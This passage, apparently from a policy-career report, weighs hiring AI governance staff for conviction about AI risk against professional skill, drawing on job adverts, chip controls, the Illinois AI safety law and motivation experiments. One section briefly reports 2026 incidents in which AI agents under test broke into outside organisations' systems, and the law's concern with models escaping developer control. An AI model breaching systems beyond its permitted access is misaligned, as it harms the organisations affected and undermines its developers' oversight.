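Several people in the 2026 interviews thought employers should hire for professional skill because it takes longer to develop than an understanding of AI risk. They said a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most jobs outside research in weeks, but needed years or decades to acquire judgement and outside contacts. One organisation had hired a senior person with no background in AI safety to deal with other institutions, and reported a very large benefit. A reader who had run a small AI safety group was sceptical. He wrote that people would need a great deal of individual mentoring to learn that fast, and he doubted that anyone provided it.

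80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 guide to senior management jobs, partly supports the sceptic. It says that much of the field's knowledge is unwritten and takes time to absorb, and that busy staff hesitate to spend time on training. It also says that a senior manager may have to stand in for the organisation's leaders. Leaders who think humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend a budget differently from those of an ordinary charity, and a deputy who does not follow their reasoning will make choices they would not have made. The guide adds that people work better and are happier when they believe in their employer's mission. This last point is about motivation, and someone could understand the leaders' reasoning perfectly without sharing it.

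The skills may also take less time to learn than the argument assumes. The leaders in Conor Barnes's survey thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty to start making a difference. If so, a convinced graduate of 22 could have that experience by 25. The leaders also thought a course or fellowship could give a talented or experienced applicant enough knowledge of AI for jobs outside technical research. Both kinds of learning are therefore fairly quick for a first or second job. The difference in time is much larger for senior posts, because a minister's trust or a reputation among regulators usually takes longer than three years to earn.

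Someone can learn from a course why some researchers expect AI systems to escape human control and still not find this likely. That knowledge is enough for most of the steps in the incident-reporting example. The European Commission seems to take this view. In its call for technology specialists, it seeks expertise in particular dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The call does not require applicants to think that loss of control is probable.

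### What job adverts ask for

Muehlhauser's reasoning implies that employers need conviction most in jobs whose work they cannot specify in advance. If so, their adverts should ask for more conviction in jobs that involve more discretion. Adverts from four employers in 2026 only partly fit that prediction.

The Centre for the Governance of AI invites people to spend three months in Washington researching a topic they choose. Its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* has no strict degree requirement and is open to people of all political backgrounds, but the centre looks for "a serious interest" in using one's career to help the world through the transition to advanced AI. Fellows explore the field for the first two weeks before settling on a topic.

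The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, asks for quite different things in different posts. Its *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert is for someone who will manage research projects and help decide what one team should study. The advert does not ask for a particular CV. The only essential requirement is that applicants want to reduce the risks that frontier AI poses to people and society. They must also say which societal risk the team should put first, and why. The institute's *Research Scientist* advert, listed on IT Jobs Watch, asks for people who work autonomously and have a "sense of mission".

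By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advert seeks "a seasoned Whitehall operator" to lead its advice to ministers. Applicants must explain why the role interests them, but all the essential criteria concern skill and experience, such as having advised ministers before. The institute's director would run the whole organisation with its chief research officer, yet the *Director AISI* notice includes even fewer questions about motivation. For this post, which pays at least £100,000, the notice asks for a record of leading complex organisations and making decisions under pressure. Candidates who do not yet understand AI systems can qualify by showing that they could learn about them quickly.

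The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, advertised for a manager to handle its partnerships with leading AI companies. CAISI asked for experience negotiating formal partnerships and finding agreement on controversial technical questions. The European Commission's legal officers need a law degree and at least two or three years of relevant practice, including hands-on work on compliance or investigations. In an earlier hiring round, policy officers needed at least three years' experience in EU digital policy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024).

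| Post | Belief, interest or neither | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and delivery adviser, AI Security Institute | Belief: must want to reduce the risks of frontier AI | Helps to set one team's research priorities |
| Research scientist, from IT Jobs Watch | Interest: "sense of mission" | How to carry out research, with much autonomy |
| Fellow, GovAI | Interest: "serious interest" in a career in the field | Own research topic, with a supervisor's advice |
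| Strategy lead, AI Security Institute | Interest: must explain interest in the role | Strategy behind advice to ministers |
| Director, AI Security Institute | Neither | The institute's strategy, with an equal co-leader |
| Partnerships manager, CAISI | Neither | How to manage dealings with AI companies |
| Legal officer, European Commission | Neither | How to apply the law in particular cases, as part of a team |

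This is partly because the jobs allow different amounts of discretion. The legal officer works from a published law, and the job notice does not mention her beliefs, while the fellow chooses her own subject and has to show that she cares about the field. The 80,000 Hours guide to management jobs describes a similar difference within nonprofits, where jobs that can be defined more clearly, such as building a personnel or IT system, usually require less prior knowledge and motivation. Employers also differ. The guide contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose detailed worldview affects all its work, with CSET, which covers many subjects and has less of an institutional view.

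But the director has more discretion than anyone else in the table, and the institute does not ask about her beliefs in its notice. This may be because ministers have already settled the institute's purpose and can replace a director who ignores it, or because she shares the leadership with a chief research officer who is responsible for the science. Judging by the adverts, employers also seem to use motivation as a substitute for a record. A candidate for director can point to twenty years of decisions, which the panel can use to judge how she might exercise her discretion. The adviser may have no relevant history, so her motivation is one of the few things the institute can ask about.

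Even the strictest of these notices requires less than Todd's sentence did. The adviser would join a team that studies how AI influences what people believe and do. Someone who worries that chatbots will manipulate voters next year, but has no view on the fate of humanity, could honestly say she wants to reduce the risks of frontier AI.

Government employers do look for other beliefs. CAISI says that candidates should be "passionate about the ideals of our American republic" and committed to the Constitution. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and 80,000 Hours warns that even a past donation to one party can rule someone out of many jobs with the other. An employer hiring someone to write AI law may care much more about the applicant's party than her views on AI.

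Adverts can understate what an employer wants. Applicants for the strategy lead post have a short interview about their understanding of the institute's mission, and later an informal conversation with its leaders. A candidate who called the mission foolish would presumably not get the job, even if they met the essential criteria.

### Whether skilled people would stay

A skilled person who does not care much about AI may move to health or trade when a better post comes up, or accept other work in the same office. 80,000 Hours warns that people who do care can find it hard to keep their government work focused on AI safety, so someone who cares less would presumably move to other work sooner.

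Many jobs, however, require a person to keep working on AI. A contract agent in the EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act for the length of the contract, which can be up to six years. The institute in London expects its director to stay for at least three years. Much of the work also has a natural end, so a lawyer who drafts an excellent definition has made her contribution even if she moves to another field the next year. The danger of drifting away from AI is greater in a congressional office, where a staffer covers many issues and can neglect AI without changing jobs. But turnover in these offices is often high, and staffers convinced of long-term AI risk leave too, because the work often involves long hours and low job security.

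An example with invented numbers illustrates the value of staying in the field. Suppose a skilled outsider does three units of good a year and has a 20% chance of leaving the field each year. A convinced novice does one unit a year for five years and two a year after that, with only a 5% chance of leaving each year. After ten years, the outsider has an expected total of 13.4 units and the novice 11.5. The novice pulls ahead in the thirteenth year and keeps adding to her lead, because by then the outsider has almost certainly left. On these figures, the outsider is the better choice if the decisive years are likely to come soon, and the novice if they are likely to come in the 2040s.

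An organisation can also employ one person to keep asking whether a rule still serves its purpose and another to negotiate its clauses, provided that the negotiator listens to the strategist. But a negotiator under pressure may concede the point the strategist cares about most. Someone who can do both jobs avoids that risk, though few people can.

### Whether employers know who does well

The surveys record what employers want and struggle to find. Employers can be wrong about what makes a good employee, and none of the surveys followed anyone after they were hired. This limitation applies equally to BlueDot's finding that applicants must care about AI risk and to the finding that policy experience is scarce.

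Some employers do seem to misjudge people. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had told her that former officials were too rigid and rule-bound for the field, though her own work had often involved completely new problems and too little information. The interviewers who spoke to the eight organisations also suspected that managers sometimes mistake unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary for lack of concern. A test of conviction might therefore fail an experienced official because she had never heard the usual phrases, and pass a graduate who had learned them from blogs but had little conviction.

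A long CV can also mislead. One organisation found that applicants with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well because she set sensible priorities and was thorough. This counts against using experience as a measure of skill, and so against hiring on experience alone.

Their best reply is that employers can test skill directly, and some do. GovAI pays shortlisted applicants to complete a remote work test. The AI Security Institute asks would-be strategy leads to prepare a ministerial briefing of no more than two pages and then explain the judgements behind it. Such tests are a better guide to skill than a job title, provided they test the right thing. One applicant in the 2026 interviews described a test that focused on a different skill from the main one the job required. A briefing written in a few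 days also cannot show whether its author will notice, five years later, that a rule has stopped working.

An employer would have to hire some people with conviction and some without, put them in similar jobs and compare their work after several years to find out whether conviction improves performance. An organisation that always requires conviction cannot make this comparison. The AI Security Institute lists concern about AI's risks as essential for one post and does not mention it among the criteria for another, so it is better placed to learn the answer than most of the nonprofits in the surveys.

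## Supporting the same policy for different reasons

An employer has little reason to ask whether officials are convinced of long-term AI risk if they would draft the same clause either way. So the importance of conviction depends partly on how often people with different reasons want the same policy. Legal scholars studied that question long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Agreement without a shared theory

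In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) asked how law is possible among people who sharply disagree about basic values. He answered that they often reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without settling the deeper principle. For example, some people may support a law protecting endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine.

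One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. They based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. They could not base them on how much punishment each crime deserved, because everyone ranked the crimes differently, or on deterrence, because nobody had evidence of how small changes in a sentence would affect crime.

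Sunstein thinks such agreements save time and help people live together. Someone who loses a case can accept the result more easily when nobody has rejected her whole worldview. But he admits that agreement does not make a rule good. Everyone might agree on what a ban on working before the age of twenty means, and it would still be a bad rule. The commission may also have copied earlier judges' prejudices into its guidelines.

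People can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about particular cases. When legislators create a regulatory agency, they often require its rules to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave others to decide what that means. An official can enforce a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without a theory of road safety, but one who has to decide what counts as a reasonable precaution in training an AI model will draw on her own beliefs about what could go wrong.

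In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy. They saw researchers dividing loosely into those concerned with present harms and those concerned with more distant ones, and feared that policymakers would treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. They recommended setting a disagreement aside when nobody is likely to resolve it soon and a shared problem is urgent. For example, a researcher who wants to limit AI surveillance to protect people's privacy today can draft the same limits as one who fears that a government could use such surveillance to entrench its values permanently. Stix and Maas saw similar openings in military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse.

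Stix and Maas's historical examples suggest what a field can gain from such cooperation. In 2003, a public dispute between two leading figures in nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left the public with a caricature of the subject. By contrast, after the Baruch negotiations on atomic weapons failed, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems kept to a few concrete goals, built links with policymakers and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate their point, so the cases show that cooperation can help, but not how often it does.

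### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor names

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called it a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. They argued that policies and working relationships established now could affect what happens much later, and that people who work on present problems could use forecasts from those who focus on the long term.

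Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and argued that the names combine four separate questions:

- how advanced the AI systems are;
- how far in the future their effects lie;
- how certain those effects are;
- how extreme they are.

Brundage, for example, defines short-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how capable the AI is. The answers to the four questions can combine in many ways. Algorithms that companies use today could entrench inequality for generations. A terrorist attack planned with the help of a chatbot might cause extreme harm as soon as next year.

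The names can also lead people to argue against views that nobody holds. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and the researcher Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was close. The real disagreement was about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet.

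An employer learns little by asking applicants whether they are "long-term" people. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within five years is worried about the near future, while a lawyer who represents warehouse workers may be thinking about how algorithms will affect her clients' grandchildren.

A worker's reason for supporting a measure matters only when different reasons would lead to different decisions. Suppose that happens in 5% of an official's decisions, and that deciding such a case for the wrong reason loses ten units of value. Having the right reason then adds an average of half a unit per decision. A colleague whose skill adds one unit to every decision is the better choice, even if she has the wrong reason. If the reasons lead to different decisions in 20% of cases, the right reason adds an average of two units per decision, and the employer should prefer it to that amount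 of skill.

### Controls on advanced chips

Two quite different groups have reasons to support American controls on chip exports. National security hawks want to keep the United States ahead of China in military and economic power. People worried about an AI catastrophe can support the controls because advanced chips are scarce physical objects that governments can count, which makes it possible to limit how many groups can train a dangerous system.

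In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on the remote use of chips, which the House had voted to restrict in January. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. They also need one to send the chips to any customer in five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a think tank's estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

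The public case for the rule was about rivalry and enforcement. The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The department was also under political pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

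Someone who fears human extinction could have written much of the same rule. For example, it adds together the computing power of linked data centres so that a company cannot avoid the limit by dividing its work among several small sites. A hawk and a person worried about catastrophe would both want that clause. A drafter who knows how companies rent computing power is more useful than one who only agrees with either of them.

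They would disagree about what the controls are ultimately for. As a crude model, suppose the hawk wants the largest possible gap between American and Chinese computing power, while the worried person wants the smallest combined total, because she thinks more computing power brings dangerous systems closer. The figures below are invented.

| | United States | China | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
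| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| Tighter controls | 100 | 10 | 90 | 110 |
| Sales of older chips, with the profits spent on American data centres | 115 | 30 | 85 | 145 |
| An agreed limit on both countries | 60 | 15 | 45 | 75 |

The hawk and the worried person both prefer tighter controls to the starting point. The hawk also prefers selling older chips to the starting point because the gap grows, but the worried person objects because the total grows too. The worried person supports an agreed limit, while the hawk objects to it.

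The sale of older chips to China is already disputed. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, had repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Officials who all want to beat China also disagree about these sales. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) mentions divisions within the Trump administration over how to regulate them.

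A deal with China would be a harder test for a coalition that supports chip controls for different reasons. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi also wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, so for now the United States can keep its chip controls under the agreement. If China offered to admit inspectors to its data centres in exchange for access to better chips, a person worried about catastrophe might accept, since she values the controls as a way of limiting dangerous systems and inspections might do that better. A hawk would probably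 refuse to give up the lead.

The model leaves out people who fear a catastrophe but still want a large American lead, which they hope would give careful companies time to slow down. These people might reject the same deal. Muehlhauser found that people convinced of the risk disagree about what helps, so an employer could not predict an official's advice on China just from knowing that she was convinced.

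Officials in the Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications for the new licences case by case, which gives them some discretion. They will reject an obvious front for smugglers whatever they think about long-term AI risk. They might disagree about a request to supply older chips to a Chinese hospital group with inspectors on site. The department can limit the effect of their personal views by giving them guidance on such cases, if its leaders have agreed on how to weigh them.

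### The Illinois law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) attracted support from a more varied group. The state House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Tech Jack Solutions, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and undergo an annual independent audit.

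*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, summarises the law's definition of catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to mass casualties or property damage by helping someone with weapons, carrying out an attack on its own, or escaping its developer's control.

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, spoke of transparency, accountability and "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Pritzker emphasised that AI could improve economic growth and quality of life "when managed properly", according to CBS News's *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. He also complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a similar law. OpenAI, which is subject to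 the law, endorsed it as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law closely resembles those of California and New York, so a company may also have welcomed it as a way to avoid different rules in each state.

Edly-Allen's reason is the closest to long-term AI safety, but it does not depend on the far future. The catastrophe she wants to prevent could happen next year and kill Illinois voters. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, she cares about how extreme the effects would be, whenever they come.

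A particular staffer's reasons for supporting the bill hardly mattered while almost everyone supported it. They would matter more if companies later asked the legislature to weaken it. Suppose an amendment meant that an AI escaping its developer's control no longer counted as a catastrophic risk. People worried about losing control of AI would oppose the amendment, while someone who mainly wanted companies to be accountable might accept it to keep the audits.

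If the amendment removed the audits instead, supporters of accountability would probably fight hardest. The audits check whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. A person worried about catastrophe might therefore trade the audits for minimum safety standards. A supporter of transparency might consider those standards a much bigger step than the one she had voted for.

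The deadline for reporting incidents could divide supporters too. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours and California's law gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An official who wants to stop an attack in progress needs the shorter deadline, but a researcher who wants a reliable public record could accept the longer one. Companies might care most about a clause that prevents cities from making their own AI rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists it among the features that distinguish the Illinois law from the other two.

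The greatest strain among supporters might come from getting a national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports that they hoped the three states, which lawmakers think account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, would create one. If Congress then replaced all three states' laws with a weaker one, supporters who mainly wanted a single rule for the whole country would get it, but those who wanted the audits would lose them.

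A staffer who negotiates amendments has to know which clauses her side cannot give up. A legislator can tell her in advance, except when the other side proposes wording nobody expected.

### The incidents of 2026

About a week after Pritzker signed the law, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

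Officials from both parties demanded action in the months that followed. Axios reported in September that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, accused the Trump administration of ignoring AI safety while the people building the most powerful systems were "sounding the alarm", according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. She was responding to the developers' warnings in general, so her remarks are weaker evidence of how officials reacted to the break-ins than Hawley's investigation is.

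The incidents gave officials reasons to act that didn't depend on any view of the long run. One company's software had entered another organisation's systems without permission. A senator who cares about computer crime could investigate that, and so could a regulator who wants companies to pay for the damage they cause. On all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions, the intrusion was close to a typical near-term problem: it involved existing systems, had immediate effects, certainly happened, and was far from a catastrophe.

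Someone worried about losing control of AI would see the same events as an early warning. Stix and Maas noted in 2021 that people disagree about whether failures of present systems are small-scale examples of what more advanced ones might do. Both groups can support stricter testing rules and faster incident reporting. If companies then secure their tests and nothing similar happens for three years, the senator may reasonably consider the matter closed. The worried person would still want to know whether the next generation of models could escape from the improved tests.

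Agreeing on the reasons for a policy does not guarantee action, either. Hochul complained that Trump thought a single president with a high IQ could manage the technology, and that congressional leaders had left town early. Illinois, meanwhile, had passed its law before the break-ins. Its legislators considered escape from a developer's control a danger worth naming before they could cite what happened at Hugging Face.

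### When circumstances change

Someone who thinks the career requires conviction can object that people who support a policy for different reasons will agree only until circumstances change, and that what they do then will depend on their reasons. If China learned to make chips as good as Nvidia's, the hawk would have little reason to keep the export controls. The worried person would still want to reduce the risk from AI and would need another way to do it, perhaps an agreement with China that the hawk would oppose. Rapid changes in AI are likely to cause such splits just as governments have to make their most important decisions.

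Stix and Maas warn that incompletely theorized agreements, in which people support the same policy for different reasons, can be brittle because nobody has examined where the shared support ends. They call these agreements a "stopgap". Two groups that quickly agree on one policy may also never have the conversation that would have led them both to a better one. If they agree only that companies should develop AI responsibly, they have postponed their argument without agreeing on a policy. Stix and Maas therefore advise people to agree on something as concrete as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

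The usual reply is that political coalitions have always worked like this. Legislatures would pass almost nothing if their members had to share a philosophy first, and Sunstein thinks incompletely theorized agreements are important in any well-functioning democracy with a varied population. These agreements can also last a long time. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, from its signing in 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. A law also stays in force after some of its supporters lose interest, unless its opponents have the votes to repeal it. Illinois companies would still have to hire auditors in 2030 even if half the legislators who voted for the audits had lost interest in them.

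This is a good reply for people who administer an existing law, but it does not explain who gets a law started or renews the coalition when it weakens. Sunstein observes that ambitious theories of what is right have driven many social movements in democratic politics, including the women's movement and the environmental movement. The endangered species law needed the votes of people who were thinking of medicines, but it probably also needed a few people who cared enough about the animals to keep asking for it. An advocacy group that wants to keep loss of control in the Illinois law should have some staff who would still care about that clause after several quiet years, but the state can hire lawyers to check the audit reports without asking whether they care about it.

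## What studies of motivation at work have found

The advocacy group that wants staff who care about a clause assumes that people who care work differently from people who don't. Surveys of AI governance employers are little help in testing this assumption because they did not follow anyone after hiring. Economists have tested it in other occupations. Some studies randomly assigned people to causes they liked or disliked, and others varied what a job advert promised.

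### Why a shared mission can replace pay

Researchers who study government workers call the wish to serve the public "public service motivation" and treat it as a measurable trait. James Perry and Lois Wise wrote about it in 1990. *Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2013) credits Patrick Francois with showing theoretically in 2000 that this motivation can lead people to work harder even when their pay hardly depends on results.

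In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) studied public agencies and nonprofits, which pursue a mission other than profit. They argued that an employer whose staff share its mission has less need for "high-powered" incentives, meaning pay that rises steeply with output. They also argued that selecting staff who share the mission can make an organisation more conservative and resistant to innovation.

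Carpenter and Gong turn the main idea into a simple model. A worker chooses the level of effort e at which

p + θM′(e) = C′(e).

Here p is her pay for each extra unit of output, C′(e) is the burden of a little more effort, and M′(e) is the satisfaction that a little more effort brings to someone who believes in the cause. θ is 1 if she shares the employer's mission and −1 if she opposes it, and the term with M′(e) disappears if she is indifferent. A supporter therefore has a reason to work even when p is zero. Each further hour satisfies a supporter a little less and bothers an opponent a little less, so paying by results should change the opponent's effort more.

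### Letters for a candidate

Carpenter and Gong tested the model during the 2012 US presidential election. They surveyed students about their politics in September and brought 207 of them into a laboratory starting about two weeks later. Each student first spent 15 minutes preparing letters for the college without pay, to measure their ability. Carpenter and Gong then randomly assigned each student to spend another 15 minutes on letters for either Barack Obama, the Democrat, or Mitt Romney, the Republican. The letters were for independent voters in a contested Ohio county. Some students received a flat $20, and others also got 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

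Random assignment matters here because people usually choose causes they like, and those who choose to work for a cause may be harder workers anyway. Students assigned to their own party's candidate completed 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 completed by students assigned to the opposing candidate. Most of the gap arose because 35 of the 103 students assigned to the opposing candidate completed no letters, compared with one of the 104 assigned to their own party's candidate. Among students who did some work, those assigned to their own party's candidate completed about 19% more letters.

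Paying for each letter reduced the difference between supporters and opponents, as the model predicts. On the flat wage, supporters completed 14.7 letters on average and opponents 6.3. With a payment for each letter, the averages were 16.6 and 11.8. Most jobs in AI governance pay a fixed salary, so a shared purpose probably makes more difference there than it would in a job with bonuses.

But someone who is unconvinced about AI risk usually doubts the cause or has no view of it, and seldom opposes it. To estimate what indifferent people would do, Carpenter and Gong looked at students who had kept all of a possible $100 when invited to share it with a campaign. These students averaged 12.8 letters. Among students who had given something, supporters averaged 15.8 letters, 23% more than the indifferent students, and opponents averaged 7.3, 43% fewer. Carpenter and Gong conclude that hiring people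 who oppose the mission might hurt an organisation more than attracting believers helps it.

Even the 23% figure may be misleading, because most of the students who gave nothing did favor a party. The averages imply that they completed about 15 letters for their own side and 11 for the other, so mild supporters worked almost as hard as keen ones. Carpenter and Gong likewise found that, among supporters, the size of a student's gift had no clear relation to output. This weakens the case for requiring conviction from applicants who are already sympathetic. The evidence is thin, though, because strong feeling has little chance to affect 15 minutes of clerical work and might matter far more in the tenth year of a frustrating job.

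Another experiment, reported in *What drives motivated agents*, found that workers cared mostly about whether their employer shared their mission, and less about working for the right mission. An official convinced of long-term AI risk might therefore lose much of her extra drive in a ministry that has no interest in AI safety.

### Health workers in Zambia

Carpenter and Gong chose who worked for whom, so they did not measure who would apply. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) studied applicants. In 2010 Zambia's government created a civil service post for health workers who visit families in remote areas, and set out to hire two for each of 167 communities. The health ministry wanted technically able people but feared that ambition would displace concern for others. Its director of human resources asked whether future recruits would "be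 connected to the community".

The researchers randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups and advertised the same job, with the same qualifications, in both. In one group, the recruitment poster offered contact with medical experts and a route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer. In the other, it offered the chance to prevent illness among family and neighbours and to become a respected local leader.

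All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so the researchers could attribute later differences in performance to the kind of people each poster had attracted. To check that the training had worked, they gave recruits 50 beans to divide among cards that named benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 16% of their beans on the card for a good career, and the others put 12%. Nearly two years later, the figures were 16% and 15%.

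The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results, averaging 24.8 points against 23.3. The researchers measured concern for the community by asking applicants whether they expected to stay there and having them choose among pictures of two circles, "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees. Average concern was somewhat lower in the career districts (2.34 against 2.51), with the shortfall among applicants with weaker exam results, though a gap of that size could easily be chance. Local panels then chose mainly on skill. The people they hired were equally concerned in both groups (2.55), but those in the career districts were better qualified.

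Ashraf and colleagues explain this by what applicants could earn elsewhere. Suppose the job pays 10 and nobody values helping the community at more than 6. Someone who could earn 13 in another job applies only if she values helping at 3 or more, and the ablest applicant could earn 16 and values helping at 6. If the job also offers career prospects worth 3, the person who could earn 13 applies even if she doesn't care about helping at all, which lowers the applicants' average concern for the community. But the ablest applicant could now earn 19, and she too must value helping at 6. An employer who hires at random from the second pool therefore gets people who care less on average, while one who hires the ablest gets more skilled people who care just as much.

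Over 18 months, the better-qualified recruits made 29% more household visits than the others, and about two thirds of the extra visits were returns to families they had already seen. They worked similar hours to the others, so they probably planned better, which matters where homes are far apart and the roads are bad. The number of women giving birth at health centres in their districts rose by 30% relative to the other districts. About 16% of children in their districts were underweight, compared with 21% in the others. This last result is less certain, because if the posters had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large 6 to 11% of the time, depending on the test.

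Any trade-off between skill and concern was therefore limited to people the panels did not hire. This gives some support to putting skill first, but the two groups of recruits cared equally about their communities, so Ashraf and colleagues could measure only how much extra skill helps among people who already care. How well skilled people work without that concern remains untested in their study.

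They expect similar results elsewhere under three conditions: applicants know that the job does good, selectors can recognise ability, and able people could earn more in other jobs. A government post testing AI models probably meets the last condition, because a good engineer could earn more at an AI company. An engineer who applies anyway probably cares about something besides pay, though it might be public service or the technical problems rather than long-term AI risk. A well-paid policy post at an AI company may not meet that condition. Able people will want the job whether or not they care about the good it does, so an employer who wants them to care has to find another way to tell if they do.

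James Wintrup criticised the experiment in *Promising careers?* (2021), drawing on ethnographic research and interviews from 2019 and 2020. After the experiment, Zambia's government had recruited thousands of health workers with the career poster but had not built the career ladder it advertised. Wintrup held the government responsible, but also faulted the economists for treating the recruits as ordinary civil servants when governments are known to be reluctant to offer careers to health workers like these. In a commentary, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2021) accepted that he had raised important questions about the uses of randomised trials. Their own figures show that promotion was rare, since by 2019 only 5 of the first 307 health workers had applied for higher professional training and 3 had won places. The criticism does not undermine the 18-month comparison, but that comparison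 does not show that people who come for a career will keep working as hard once they learn there isn't one.

### Pay in Mexico and Uganda

Two other experiments varied what applicants expected to earn, and reached different results. In Mexico, according to Ashraf and colleagues' summary, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) found that higher salaries for civil service jobs attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as public-spirited. In Uganda, Erika Deserranno (2019) found that higher expected earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying to a nonprofit for a job that combined health promotion with commercial work.

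A plausible explanation is that the Ugandan applicants used the pay to judge what kind of job it was. When a job mixes selling with helping, high earnings suggest that it is mostly selling. Applicants to a tax office already know what kind of work it does. A policy job at an AI company is also ambiguous, since the holder may spend her time reducing risks or protecting the company from regulation. A very high salary there could put off the people who care most about the risks, while the same salary at a regulator might not. Deserranno also found that recruits who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to leave within two years, which gives employers a practical reason to describe a job honestly.

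### Wanting and believing

All these researchers studied what people want, by asking which candidate a student preferred or how closely an applicant identified with her neighbours. Conviction about AI also includes beliefs about what will happen, and none of the experiments varied such beliefs. A Zambian health worker already knows that children in her area go hungry, but two equally public-spirited officials working on AI governance can disagree about whether the main danger exists.

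In a crude model, a person's extra effort against a danger is proportional to how much she cares about preventing it multiplied by how likely she thinks it is. An official whose concern rates 10 but who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% scores 0.2, while a colleague whose concern rates only 2 but who puts the chance at 20% scores 0.4. If people behaved this way, belief and motive would be interchangeable, and we could learn about one from experiments on the other. But they may not, since work by Greaves and colleagues on the wish to make a difference suggests that many people avoid causes where their own effort will probably achieve nothing, however much is at stake.

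Belief also affects what people work on. A public-spirited official who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely may work just as hard as a colleague who expects one, but on AI-assisted fraud. Studies of motivation can't establish whether that is a loss, because it depends on which of them is right about the danger.

The best argument for requiring conviction was that it helps people choose what to work on when nobody can tell them. Carpenter and Gong's students were given a stack of envelopes and had no such choice, so their results bear only on effort. If shared purpose raised the effectiveness of the convinced novice in the earlier illustration by 23%, from 0.3 to 0.37, she would still be well behind the skilled sceptic at 0.6. To catch up, she would need better judgement about goals, which the experiments did not test.

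### Work that nobody can count

The Zambian health workers asked each household to sign a receipt and sent the details to the ministry by text message. The researchers compared these reports with government records and what families told them. Nobody could check much of a policy adviser's work this way. Her minister may reject an excellent memo because an election is near, or accept a poor one because it suits him. Her best work in a year might be persuading a colleague to drop a bad clause before anyone else reads it.

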